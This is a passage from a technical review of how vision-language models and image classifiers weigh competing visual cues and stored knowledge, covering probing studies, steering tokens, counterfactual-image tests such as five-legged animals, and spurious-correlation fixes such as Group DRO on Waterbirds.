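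To test the explanation, Gavrikov and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of four models, each to identify the object behind every cue in a conflict. At the best layer, the probes were right 96% to 99% of the time for position and for object against text. They reached at most 86% for foreground and background, 72% for coarse and fine detail, 62% for amplitude and phase, and 49% for the colour channels. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time, or 10% for colour, which had only ten possible objects.

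These figures are averages over the cues in each conflict, which matters most for amplitude. If a probe named the phase object 95% of the time, an average of 62% would mean that it named the amplitude object only 29% of the time.

The ranking broadly fits the prompting results, but the foreground results fit less well. A probe could identify most of the objects, yet the best foreground prompt got InternVL3.5-8B to only 54.6%. The models' captions mentioned at least 92% of the objects in the pictures with two separate photographs, including those where one photograph covered the other. Information about both objects evidently reached the language model, but the prompt failed to make the model act on which one was on top.

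The 86% may be too low. The probe learned separate weights for each location. The left photograph is always in the same place, but the foreground can be in any corner, so the probe had a harder task with the foreground. It also had only 1,200 training pictures, each with about a million or more input numbers.

A low probe score doesn't prove that information is missing. In Gemma-4-12B, which has no separate vision encoder, probes on the language model's input scored 14% to 30%, even for conflicts where probes inside the language model reached 96% or more. The information must have been in the input, in a form that a linear probe could not decode.

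A probe can also find information in a model that the model's answer does not depend on. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could find the exact copy of a marked squiggle in a second picture. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, while a probe at the position where the model produces its answer was right 64% of the time. Removing or amplifying the signal the probe had read changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

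In a second task in that study, models had to match corresponding points on two different objects of the same kind. The visual tokens contained the match, but it never reached the answer position. Training 0.02% of the parameters, in the parts of the model that compare the two images, raised scores by 25 to 28 points. A prompt can therefore fail at several stages after the encoder.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to estimate how often this happens with ordinary photographs. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of an object, such as a traffic light. Their probe found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of the other's. To allow for the probe's mistakes, they repeated the test on images altered to make the evidence easier or harder to find, and calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Those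 bounds rest on an assumption about how the probe behaves on the altered images, but they suggest that the encoder usually preserves the colour of a traffic light, even if it loses an object hidden in the red channel.

A prompt seems unable to select a cue that the model never receives. Amplitude is the most convincing example, because the results from probes, captions and prompts all agree. This explanation is at best incomplete for the foreground.

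### Training 32 vectors

The researchers next tried to change what the encoder passes on by adding 32 "steering tokens" to the patches of each image. Each token is a list of numbers as long as the encoder's list for one patch, so the tokens for Qwen3.5-9B contain 36,864 numbers in total. The model's own weights stay frozen.

The 32 steering tokens start as small random numbers and go through every layer of the encoder with the image patches. In each layer, the tokens and patches exchange information, so the tokens can change how the encoder represents the image. The connector then merges the 32 tokens into eight, and the language model receives four before the visual tokens and four after them, so these eight also work like a prompt made of numbers instead of words.

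Training adjusts only these numbers, to reduce the following loss:

loss = −log(probability of the target object) − λ × log(total probability of the objects in the picture)

The first term of the loss rewards the target cue. The second penalises answers that name an absent object, and λ, usually 5, sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the target is a boat in the background with a cat in front of it. If the model gives the boat a probability of 0.30 and the cat 0.60, the loss is about 1.73. If training changes these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.36.

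The researchers trained one set of tokens for each cue in two models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, and tested them on kinds of object that weren't in the training data. Foreground and background rose to between 96.9% and 99.3%, where prompts had reached at most 68.4% in the same models. Coarse detail rose to about 99% in both models. Fine detail reached 98.7% in InternVL3.5-8B and 87.4% in Qwen3.5-9B. So the encoders can make these cues available, though they don't do so clearly by default. Because the tokens act on both the encoder and the language model, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

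Colour was harder. In Qwen3.5-9B, the tokens raised the green channel to 86.2%, but red only to 44.7% and blue to 29.7%. In InternVL3.5-8B, they could raise each channel above 90%, but 12% to 28% of the answers then named an object that was not in the picture. A stronger penalty removed most of these answers, but it also removed all or nearly all of the gain for red and blue. Steering towards amplitude failed in both models.

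Models have also struggled with colour in other studies. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used colour words printed in ink of another colour. CLIP favoured the word, and shifting its internal representation towards the ink colour worked less well than shifting it towards the word. *HueManity* (2025) tested models on characters hidden in patterned plates like those opticians use to check for colour blindness. In-context examples often made the results worse, and fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B on 500 examples brought no improvement. But the fine-tuning also cut the model's accuracy on plain characters from 80% to 0%. The training may have gone wrong, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence of a limit in the model's design.

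Steering tokens fall between a prompt and fine-tuning. They require access to the weights and up to 320,000 training pictures, though a program can generate and label these from a few hundred photographs. They do not correct the original training data or the weights, so the model returns to its old preferences without the tokens.

This is an advantage for some purposes, because one copy of Qwen3.5-9B can work with foreground tokens for one question and background tokens for the next, whereas repainting ImageNet made shape the preferred cue for every later user of the network. Someone still has to know which cue each question needs. The effect of the tokens persisted across ten wordings of the neutral question, changing by at most 6.7 points. The researchers did not report tests on ordinary photographs or other tasks, where the tokens might do harm.

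### Forced choices and artificial pictures

A person who sees an apple beside a boat would normally mention both, and so did most of the captions. Requiring a one-letter answer therefore creates part of the conflict. Still, Qwen3.5-9B favoured the same cues when it could answer in its own words. The exact percentages were less stable, with its preference for the object over the text ranging from 68.8% to 99.0% across ten neutral wordings.

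The pictures also differ in how much they resemble real problems. Words appear over objects on packaging and in attempts to mislead a model with a written label, and a plain prompt worked almost perfectly on pictures of this kind. Few people need to name an object hidden in the red channel, and those who do can extract the channel with image-editing software.

All 15 models have publicly downloadable weights and at most 38 billion parameters, and the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off. Larger commercial models might follow prompts about the foreground or fine detail better, since larger models in the Qwen3.5 family did. Within that family, models did not get steadily better with size at following prompts for the colour channels or amplitude.

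## Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

In the conflicts described so far, the picture supported both answers. A counterfactual image, such as a picture of a dog with five legs, supports only one, but a model asked to count the legs will probably still answer four.

Earlier tests of this problem often named the unusual feature in the question, such as by asking whether a car has square wheels, so a wrong answer could come from the wording. ViLP, a test by Luo, Cao and colleagues, includes a picture of a horse with humps and the question of which animal in the image stores fat in its humps. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) object that a horse with humps is arguably no longer a horse. Their own test, VLMBias, uses neutral questions, mostly about things anyone can count, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

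### Seven kinds of altered picture

An image generator drew 91 well-known animals and then added a leg to each, which gave 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The researchers also altered logos, flags, chess sets, game boards and optical illusions. For the seventh kind of picture they invented grids in which the number of marks per cell follows a pattern, except in one cell. They checked the pictures by hand and showed each one at three sizes.

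They tested five leading models from early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the test pictures, the models were right 17.05% of the time on average, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual fact, such as four legs for a dog.

| Subject | What the models had to report | Correct | Expected answer |
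|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Legs | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | Stripes, circles and similar parts | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | Stars or stripes | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi sets | Pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | Rows, columns or lines | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Yes or no | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | Marks in the odd cell | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The overall average slightly overstates how well the models did. The illusion questions have only two possible answers, and that row includes unaltered illusions, so a model that guessed would score 50%. Without that row, the average falls to about 11%. The grids also differ from the other tasks, because no model could have learned the pattern in training. The expected answer for a grid is the number that the surrounding cells suggest.

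The perfect score on normal pictures shows that the models knew the subjects, but not that they counted anything, since a model that always answered from stored knowledge would also score 100%. The models also did poorly at comparing pictures. When shown the normal and the altered animal side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs, they correctly said no for only 11.76% of the pairs.

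People can do the task if they have time to look. In an online study with 78 participants, which covered only the animals, people who saw an altered picture for 0.2 seconds counted correctly 50.00% of the time and gave the usual number 34.44% of the time. With two seconds, they were right 93.75% of the time. After a quick glance, then, people make the same kind of error as the models, though much less often.

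### Prompts, examples and tools

Vo and colleagues then tried to correct the answers without retraining the models. Telling the models to answer only from what is visible raised the average from 17.05% to 18.92%, and asking them to double-check raised it to 19.75%. Telling them to locate each leg before counting raised the score for animals from 2.12% to 2.80%.

In-context examples had mixed results, although the researchers summarised them as not helping. Before each question about legs, the researchers showed two models a normal animal and a five-legged one, both correctly labelled. Accuracy for o4-mini rose only from 0.18% to 1.84%, and some of its replies contained doubts about the labels. Accuracy for GPT-4.1 rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, and reached 60.81% with an added hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs.

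That last figure probably overstates how much counting took place, because the hint rules out the usual number and about three quarters of the test animals had five legs, like the one in the example. The same hint cut o4-mini's share of usual answers from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy reached only 8.30%, so most of its answers were now other wrong numbers.

Removing the background had a larger effect. The researchers cut out the relevant object or, for drawn images such as flags, removed or changed the familiar surroundings. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers fell by about 41 points. About half of the answers that changed became correct, and the rest became other wrong numbers. This suggests that the familiar setting triggers the stored answer, but also that the models were not very good at counting even without that setting.

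For the models that write out their reasoning before they answer, accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. But the models set the length of their own reasoning and may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures, so the fall doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused errors.

The researchers also gave o4-mini tools for cropping and enlarging images. Its accuracy rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%, partly because it used the tools on fewer than a third of the questions. When it did use them, it answered 51.59% of the questions correctly, but only 8.33% of those about animals.

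The models that had learned to count by pointing did best. Moondream-2B, Molmo-7B and Molmo-72B can output the coordinates of each object they find, and they averaged 36.02% accuracy across the seven subjects and 56.35% on animals. With Moondream, the researchers counted the coordinates in the output, so the model never had to state a number, and stored knowledge about dogs had less chance to affect the result. The two Molmo models could choose whether to point, and when they did, they counted legs correctly 82.78% and 90.11% of the time. They pointed more often when asked to "count" something (63% of requests) than when asked "how many" there were (39%).

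Pointing is not a general cure, however. Moondream got none of the patterned grids right, and Molmo-72B managed only 9.18% on logos.

### Whether the extra leg gets through

Vo and colleagues tested whether the encoder loses the fifth leg by using linear probes on LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model whose language model has 0.5 billion parameters. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and trained each probe to tell the two apart.

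A probe on the encoder's output was right 95.26% of the time. Probe accuracy was 91.24% after the connector and 89.08% at the last layer of the language model. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time, about the same as guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

The probe may have learned something other than the number of legs, since the image generator that added the fifth leg may have left other traces that a classifier could detect. To partly address this, the researchers also used plain drawings of four or five rectangles, on which a probe scored 99.42% and the complete model only 65.52%. Nobody has strong expectations about the number of rectangles in a drawing, so this small model was also bad at counting.

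Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, used a different method that doesn't need labels for the number of legs. They trained an image generator to redraw the original picture from the language model's activations at the visual token positions after the last layer. The generator trained only on ordinary photographs, so if it drew a fifth leg, the information had to come from those activations.

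The researchers applied this to the VLMBias animals with three small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, which had all scored near zero on the leg questions. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures. The unusual leg count survived in 93.4% of the pictures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for the other two. Fine textures were blurry, but the colours, sizes and tilted scales in other altered pictures also survived at least 92% of the time.

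This is strong evidence that the models kept the information about the fifth leg, but people did the counting in this experiment. A redrawn picture shows that the model's internal numbers contain enough information to draw five legs, but not that they contain the number five. Some of these failures may therefore come from a missing counting step, and not only from stored knowledge overriding a count the model had already made. The probes on LLaVA-OneVision provide some evidence of an actual count, as does the probe that Zhou and colleagues trained on altered animal pictures.

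The information could also fail to reach the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, as in the point-matching task described earlier. Attention is the weight a model gives to each token when it combines information. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) measured the attention from the last position to the body parts the model had to count. Those parts received 35.2% more attention when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it was wrong. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%.

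To test whether low attention causes the errors, the researchers increased the attention to those parts in 14 open models. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points, which is an upper estimate because they picked the best of 12 settings for each model. Low attention is probably only a minor part of the cause. Vo and colleagues describe a supporting case, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five circles of an altered Audi logo but still answered "four".

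### Following the picture, then ignoring it

A model that always counted from the picture would do well on VLMBias, but it would fail when someone wanted the usual fact. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether models can do both. Each of their 3,049 examples pairs an altered picture with a question that has one answer in the picture and another in common knowledge. One picture shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert, and the question is what surrounds the tower. The right answer is a desert when the prompt tells the model to consider only the image, and a city when the prompt tells it to ignore the image.

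The model gets credit only if it succeeds both times. The main score compares the probabilities of the two answers, so for each example the model must satisfy

p(desert | consider the image) > p(city | consider the image)

and

p(city | ignore the image) > p(desert | ignore the image).

A model that chose at random would pass a quarter of these pairs, and one that ignored the instruction would pass none. Six open models with up to 9 billion parameters passed 14.7% on average, so they mostly favoured the same answer under both instructions.

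The models failed more often when they had to follow the picture. With the two instructions scored separately, they succeeded 45.7% of the time when told to use the picture and 68.9% when told to ignore it. When a sentence stated the same unusual fact instead, they followed it 73.9% of the time and ignored it 69.5% of the time. The models could ignore a picture about as well as a sentence, but they were much worse at basing an answer on a picture.

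The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,136 examples about places, times and similar facts, with both instructions. This raised the average to 52.7%. Because the same picture called for different answers, the models could not do well by always following it or always ignoring it. (Balanced question-answering data works in a similar way, by pairing each question with pictures that require different answers.)

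They then looked for a smaller change that had some of the same effect. By copying internal numbers from a run with one instruction into a run with the other, they found a narrow band of layers that determined which answer came out. Within that band they trained a single vector, u, a list of numbers with length 1. If h is the model's internal list of numbers at the last position of the prompt, the method replaces it with

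h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

The first two terms remove the part of h along u, and the last puts back a fixed amount, c. Everything else in h stays the same. One value of c pushes the model towards the picture and another towards stored knowledge, so the prompt no longer needs an instruction. With this edit, the six original models passed 37.7% of the pairs. A random vector in the same place lowered the score to 5.9%, so the gain came from this particular direction.

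The researchers found the vector in the fine-tuned models because the original ones passed too few pairs to study. The vector also worked in the original models, which suggests that fine-tuning partly strengthened a distinction they could already represent. These scores also come from fairly lenient grading. When they had to write out both answers exactly, the models averaged 8.2% with instructions, 17.9% with the vector and 35.9% after fine-tuning.

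### Why counts and weights were harder

None of the fine-tuning examples were about colour, size, count or weight, but the training still improved the models' scores on most of these. The pair score for colour approached 80%, about as high as for places and times, which the models had trained on. The score for counts rose from almost nothing but remained low, and the score for weight barely changed.

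Li and colleagues attribute this to the extra step that both tasks require. A model can read the colour of a banana directly from the picture. To compare a pencil and a basketball on a balance scale, it must see which side is lower and infer that the object on that side is heavier, even when that object is the pencil. Counting requires finding each leg and keeping a total. The models had to answer immediately in this test, so they could not write out these steps.

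The results with sentences fit this explanation, since the model doesn't need the extra step when a sentence states the result. Before any training, the models passed 2.8% of the count pairs with a picture and 60.4% when a sentence gave the number. For weight, the scores were 0.5% and 29.2%. However, the weight test had only 67 examples, and a model that could reason before answering might do better on both tasks.

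More specific training does help with counting. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, trained two small Qwen models on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs. On the VLMBias animals, accuracy rose from 0% to 34.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 0% to 21.8% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on the other subjects improved much less, so learning to count legs evidently helps little with counting other things, such as the stripes in an altered logo. Zhou and colleagues got a larger gain by fine-tuning on altered pictures, which resembled the test more closely.

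### Familiar boards with reversed rules

Stored knowledge can also produce a wrong answer about a picture that nobody has altered. Alam showed 14 models finished games of tic-tac-toe, Reversi, Connect Four, and Dots and Boxes, and asked who had won or lost. In half of the questions, the prompt reversed the usual rule so that, for example, three in a row lost at tic-tac-toe. Both halves used the same boards. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

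The models averaged 67.1% with the usual rules and 52.5% with the reversed ones. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and 76.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that did better with the reversed rules.

Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words KAP and POM. A prompt might say that the player with fewer pieces is KAP and ask which player is KAP. The scores became 65.4% and 63.1%, nearly closing the gap. When the prompt added that KAP meant a favourable outcome, accuracy with the reversed rules fell back to 53.5%. The boards and the logic of the question had not changed, so the difficulty came from what the models had learned about winning.

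This gap is unlikely to come from misreading the image, because a similar one, 69.2% against 58.6%, appeared when Alam replaced the picture with a board typed out in characters. A model may read a picture correctly and still apply the familiar meaning to it. Altered pictures can hide this problem, and the experiment isolates it.

Making the images and the question less familiar also helped on VLMBias. Alam turned the images upside down and asked the models to report the number of visible legs as "ITEMs". Across the 14 models, accuracy on animals rose from 3.6% to 22.2%. The new question also added the word "visible", which may account for some of the gain. Turning the images upside down alone raised accuracy to 5.7%.

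Models trained only on the usual rules improved on those but fell below their original score on the reversed ones, and the opposite happened to models trained only on the reversed rules. Fine-tuning a model only on exceptions may therefore replace one fixed habit with another. Training on both sets of rules in two games improved results on the other two games.

### Measuring what each model expects

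VLMBias uses the same list of expected answers for every model, but models don't all learn the same facts. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that models agreed on the expected answer less than 80% of the time. The paper also reports that, in earlier tests, models could answer more than 15% of the questions correctly without any image.

They therefore ask each model every question twice, first without the picture and then with it. They drop the questions the model answers correctly without the picture and count how often it keeps its first answer on the rest. If a model gets 100 questions wrong without the pictures and repeats 30 of those answers with them, its score is 30%, and lower is better.

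The 4,500 test pictures show things that are rare but possible. One shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. Asked what he wrote, most of the leading models answered 114. Over the whole test, GPT-5.5 kept its first answer 26.01% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 28.64% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30.44%. GPT-5.5 answered 69.94% of the remaining questions correctly. Five-legged dogs may be an extreme case, but reliance on stored knowledge also affects answers about ordinary pictures.

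Ma and colleagues compared several ways to make Qwen3-VL-8B keep its first answer less often. The model originally kept it 42.67% of the time. Telling the model to focus on the image lowered this rate to 40.60%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 47.71%. The most effective method penalised the answers the model gave without an image, and lowered the rate to 32.05%. But the model's score on MMMU-Pro, a test of visual reasoning in academic subjects, fell from 55.90% to 41.88%.

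Their own method adds knowledge instead. It finds facts in which the model has at least 90% confidence, such as that water flows downward. For each fact, another language model writes 20 sentences about real exceptions, and the first model trains on them. After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B kept its first answer 35.09% of the time and scored 56.84% on MMMU-Pro. Although the training used only text, it made the model rely more on pictures, plausibly because the model no longer treated the exceptions as almost impossible.

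### How much of the failure remains

Vo and colleagues first tested five models that are now out of date. They later added GPT-5, which scored 30.72% on VLMBias, about ten points more than the best of the original five. More than half of that gain came from counting chess pieces, where GPT-5 scored 84.72%, compared with 4.76% on animals.

*CounterCount* tests a later generation of models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Alzahrani and colleagues made 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four, and mostly kept the numbers small so that counting would be easy. Sonnet 5 was right on 96.9% of the normal pictures and 47.5% of the altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open models. The average for all 16 models was 49.5%,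 and in 77% of their errors they gave the usual number.

People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, based on a majority vote of 25 people per picture. A typical individual would do somewhat worse, but the gap between people and the models is far too large for the voting to explain.

The scores near 50% come from different pictures than the 17% in 2025, and from questions with four choices, where guessing would give 25%. The difference therefore doesn't show how much models have improved. On four of the subjects in the VLMBias pictures, the 14 models Alam tested in 2026, including GPT-5.2, still averaged 11.6%. Sonnet 5 ran with its reasoning switched off, and *CounterCount* did not include the largest commercial models, which might do better.

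On the newest of these tests, strong models still get about four in ten or more of the altered pictures wrong without reasoning. The effect of reasoning is uncertain. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of four open models, accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 points. Ma and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made results worse, but they prompted a model that had not been trained to reason at length, so the two results may not conflict. In *CounterCount*, warning models that some images have unrealistic counts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did blurring everything except the parts to be counted.

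Larger models have a mixed record. Among the six open families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, accuracy on altered pictures fell with size only in Gemma-3. It rose in the other families that were tested at more than one size. The averages reported by Ma and colleagues mostly improve with scale, although they write that reliance on stored knowledge does not. Qwen2.5-VL kept its first answer 55.35% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 37.03% with 72 billion. On VLMBias the trend was reversed, with the smaller model giving the expected answer 52.56% of the time and the larger one 67.94%. A larger model probably recognises rare but real scenes better, but also has stronger stored associations, such as the usual number of stripes on a shoe.

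Nobody has shown what caused the gains in the commercial models. GPT-5's result on chess pieces fits the earlier finding that reasoning models did much better on that task than other models. The VLMBias pictures have also been public since 2025, so companies may have trained on them or on similar ones. Without access to the training data, outside researchers can't tell whether the gains came from better use of pictures or from training on this kind of puzzle.

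### When the usual number is the right answer

For VLMBias, the standard is what is in the scene. The question is about "this animal", every leg is visible, and almost everyone who has two seconds to look gives the same answer, so "four" is a misreading of the picture.

In an ordinary photograph, the same habit is often useful. A dog seen from the side may show only three legs because the fourth is behind another, but the correct answer to how many legs it has is still four. In most photographs, a leg that seems to be missing is only hidden. This may partly explain why the models in *CounterCount* had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones. They gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with a part removed, and for 22% to 36% of those with a part added, although the researchers had checked that nothing was hidden.

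The right answer can also depend on why someone is asking. A teacher who photographs the boy's homework to mark it needs to know that he wrote 110, while a classmate who photographs the same page to learn the sum needs the correct answer, 114. A remedy that always makes a model report what the picture shows would therefore help only the teacher.

Models also sometimes rely on an image when told to ignore it. Li and colleagues showed a model an image of a watermelon with a red rind, told it to ignore the image and asked for the main colour of the outer shell. It answered "red".

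## Birds photographed against the wrong background

Nobody outside Clarifai knows how many of the cows in its training photographs stood on grass, so the cow on the beach is a poor experiment. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) controlled the backgrounds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. They put 95% of the water birds on an ocean or lake and 95% of the land birds in a forest. The other 5% of each had the opposite kind of background.

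They named the set Waterbirds, and it has become the standard test case for spurious correlations. These are patterns that predict the right label in the training data but do not hold in general. A classifier has to say whether each picture shows a water bird or a land bird. The 4,795 training pictures fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
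| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

### Why ordinary training rewards reading the background

Suppose a training set has 1,000 such pictures and 950 of them have a matching background. A classifier that ignores the bird and answers from the background gets those 950 right, for an accuracy of 95%. Its 50 errors are all in the two mismatched groups, where it scores 0%. If the four groups count equally, its accuracy is (100 + 100 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 50%, no better than guessing.

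Ordinary training minimises the average loss. The loss on one picture, ℓ, is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right label a lower probability. For n pictures,

average loss = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n.

Every picture counts equally in this formula, so the 50 mismatched ones have little influence. A classifier that uses only the bird and gets 10% wrong in every group has an average error of 10%, compared with 5% for the background-reader. If we use error rates in place of losses, ordinary training would therefore favour the background-reader. The background is probably also easier to learn, because it fills most of the picture and a lake differs from a forest in colour.

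A real network can use both cues and also memorise exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 until it labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 water birds on land. Its accuracy on new pictures averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% in its worst group. It had evidently memorised many of the mismatched training pictures, which did not help it with new ones.

### Giving the rare groups more weight

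Let L₁ to L₄ be the average losses within the four groups. Two alternatives to the ordinary average are

group-reweighted loss = (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄) / 4

and

worst-group loss = max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄).

Reweighting makes each water bird on land count about 62 times as much as each land bird on land, because its group is about 62 times smaller. This raises the error of the model that classifies by background from 5% to 50%, while the error of the model that classifies by the bird stays at 10%. In the worst group, the background model's error is 100% and the bird model's is still 10%, so the bird model has the lower error under both formulas.

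Sagawa and colleagues minimised the worst-group loss with a method called group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO). The training program keeps a weight for each group and, at every step, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, so that pictures from those groups change the network more. Plain reweighting instead fixes the weights in advance from the group sizes, so a small group gets a large weight even if its pictures turn out to be easy to classify.

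Neither method has much effect once a network has memorised the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Group DRO at first reached only 76.9% accuracy in the worst group. This rose to 84.6% when the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, which made memorising harder. They then added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant. This term gives more weight to small groups, where accuracy drops most between training pictures and new ones, and it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

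These were the best results in 2019, after a wider search over settings:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Reweighted | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO gained almost 28 points in the worst group but lost 3.5 on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set. The ordinary network is still the better choice for pictures in which birds match their backgrounds as often as they did in training, but an ecologist counting seabirds that a storm has blown inland would prefer Group DRO.

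Reweighting came close to Group DRO on the bird photographs but is less dependable on other tasks. On the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, reweighting scored 64.8% in the worst group, slightly below ordinary training, while Group DRO scored 77.7%.

Some of the remaining errors on Waterbirds come from incorrect labels in the dataset. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species labelled as water birds are land birds, which lowers the measured worst-group accuracy.

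### Retraining only the last layer

Sagawa and colleagues used reweighting and Group DRO to train the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that most of it may not need correcting. They trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then tested it on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a second network, trained on Waterbirds without any mismatched pictures, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but the background often outweighed the bird in the final answer.

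ResNet-50's encoder turns a picture into 2,048 numbers. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, to a good approximation,

score(picture) ≈ score(bird alone) + score.

Suppose positive scores mean "water bird", a duck alone scores +2 and a forest alone scores −3. The duck in the forest then scores about −1, so the classifier outputs "land bird" even though the duck raised the score as it should. Smaller weights on the numbers that respond to the forest would fix the answer without changing the encoder.

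To find such weights, the researchers froze the encoder and replaced the last layer with one trained on about 500 pictures, with equal numbers from all four groups. Because there were more weights than pictures, they added a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above Group DRO's, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy reached only 87.7%.

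This flaw can therefore be fixed without correcting the whole training set. In another test, the researchers trained the encoder on Waterbirds with no mismatched pictures and used mismatched pictures only to train the last layer. This still raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%.

However, these encoders had already been trained on ImageNet. After the same correction, an encoder that started from random weights reached only 53.9% accuracy in the worst group, while one trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds reached 88.7%. Most of what the network had learned about birds evidently came from ImageNet, which is why a small balanced set was enough. Someone with a flawed dataset on an unfamiliar subject may have no such encoder to start from.

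The method was also less effective against texture bias. Training a new last layer on the repainted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far less than training the whole network on them had. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical images, retraining the last layer can improve results for the worst-performing group but leaves the classifier susceptible to misleading cues.

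An image generator can repaint backgrounds too. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes one that gives each bird four new backgrounds: an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. This corrects every training picture, but it requires an outline of the bird and means generating four new pictures for each original.

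Whether the bird or the background misleads a network depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the labels, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, and it rose to 93.1% when they removed the birds.

### Two pictures for every question

Visual question answering models answer free-form questions about photographs, and the wording of a question can mislead them just as a background can. Goyal, Khot and colleagues found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" in VQA, the most widely used dataset of the time. Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they mostly asked about things that were there.

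Goyal and colleagues tried to find a second picture for each question. They showed crowdworkers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong. The workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, including one that required a banana that was not yellow. In about 9% of the finished pairs, the two answers were still the same.

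The strongest model tested scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. Training it on the same amount of balanced data raised its balanced score to 56.1%, and training it on the full balanced set, about twice as large, raised that score to 59.1%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from more data. Another model got both pictures in a pair right 13.5% of the time before balanced training and 17.7% afterwards. It still gave the same answer to both pictures in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%.

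Balancing made guessing less effective but not useless, because the training and test questions still had similar answer frequencies. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, divided the questions differently. If "white" was a right answer to "What color is the…" in training, it was never a right answer to that type of question in the test. On the balanced data, the strongest model's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

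This test is harsh because the right answer to a test question was never right for that type of question in training. But nearly all of the answers had appeared in training with other types of question, and a person who has seen a long run of white dogs can still easily say that the next one is black. The size of the drop suggests that much of the original accuracy depended on answer frequencies.

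Later tests score the paired pictures together. In *NaturalBench* (2024), a model earns a point for a question only if it answers correctly for both pictures. Newer models still have the problem, but *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) concludes that reliance on the text of the question is "partially trainable away". The researchers rewarded Qwen3.5-4B for correct answers to questions it could not answer without the image. Accuracy also rose on other sets of questions, although the vision encoder stayed frozen.

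### Prompting against further training

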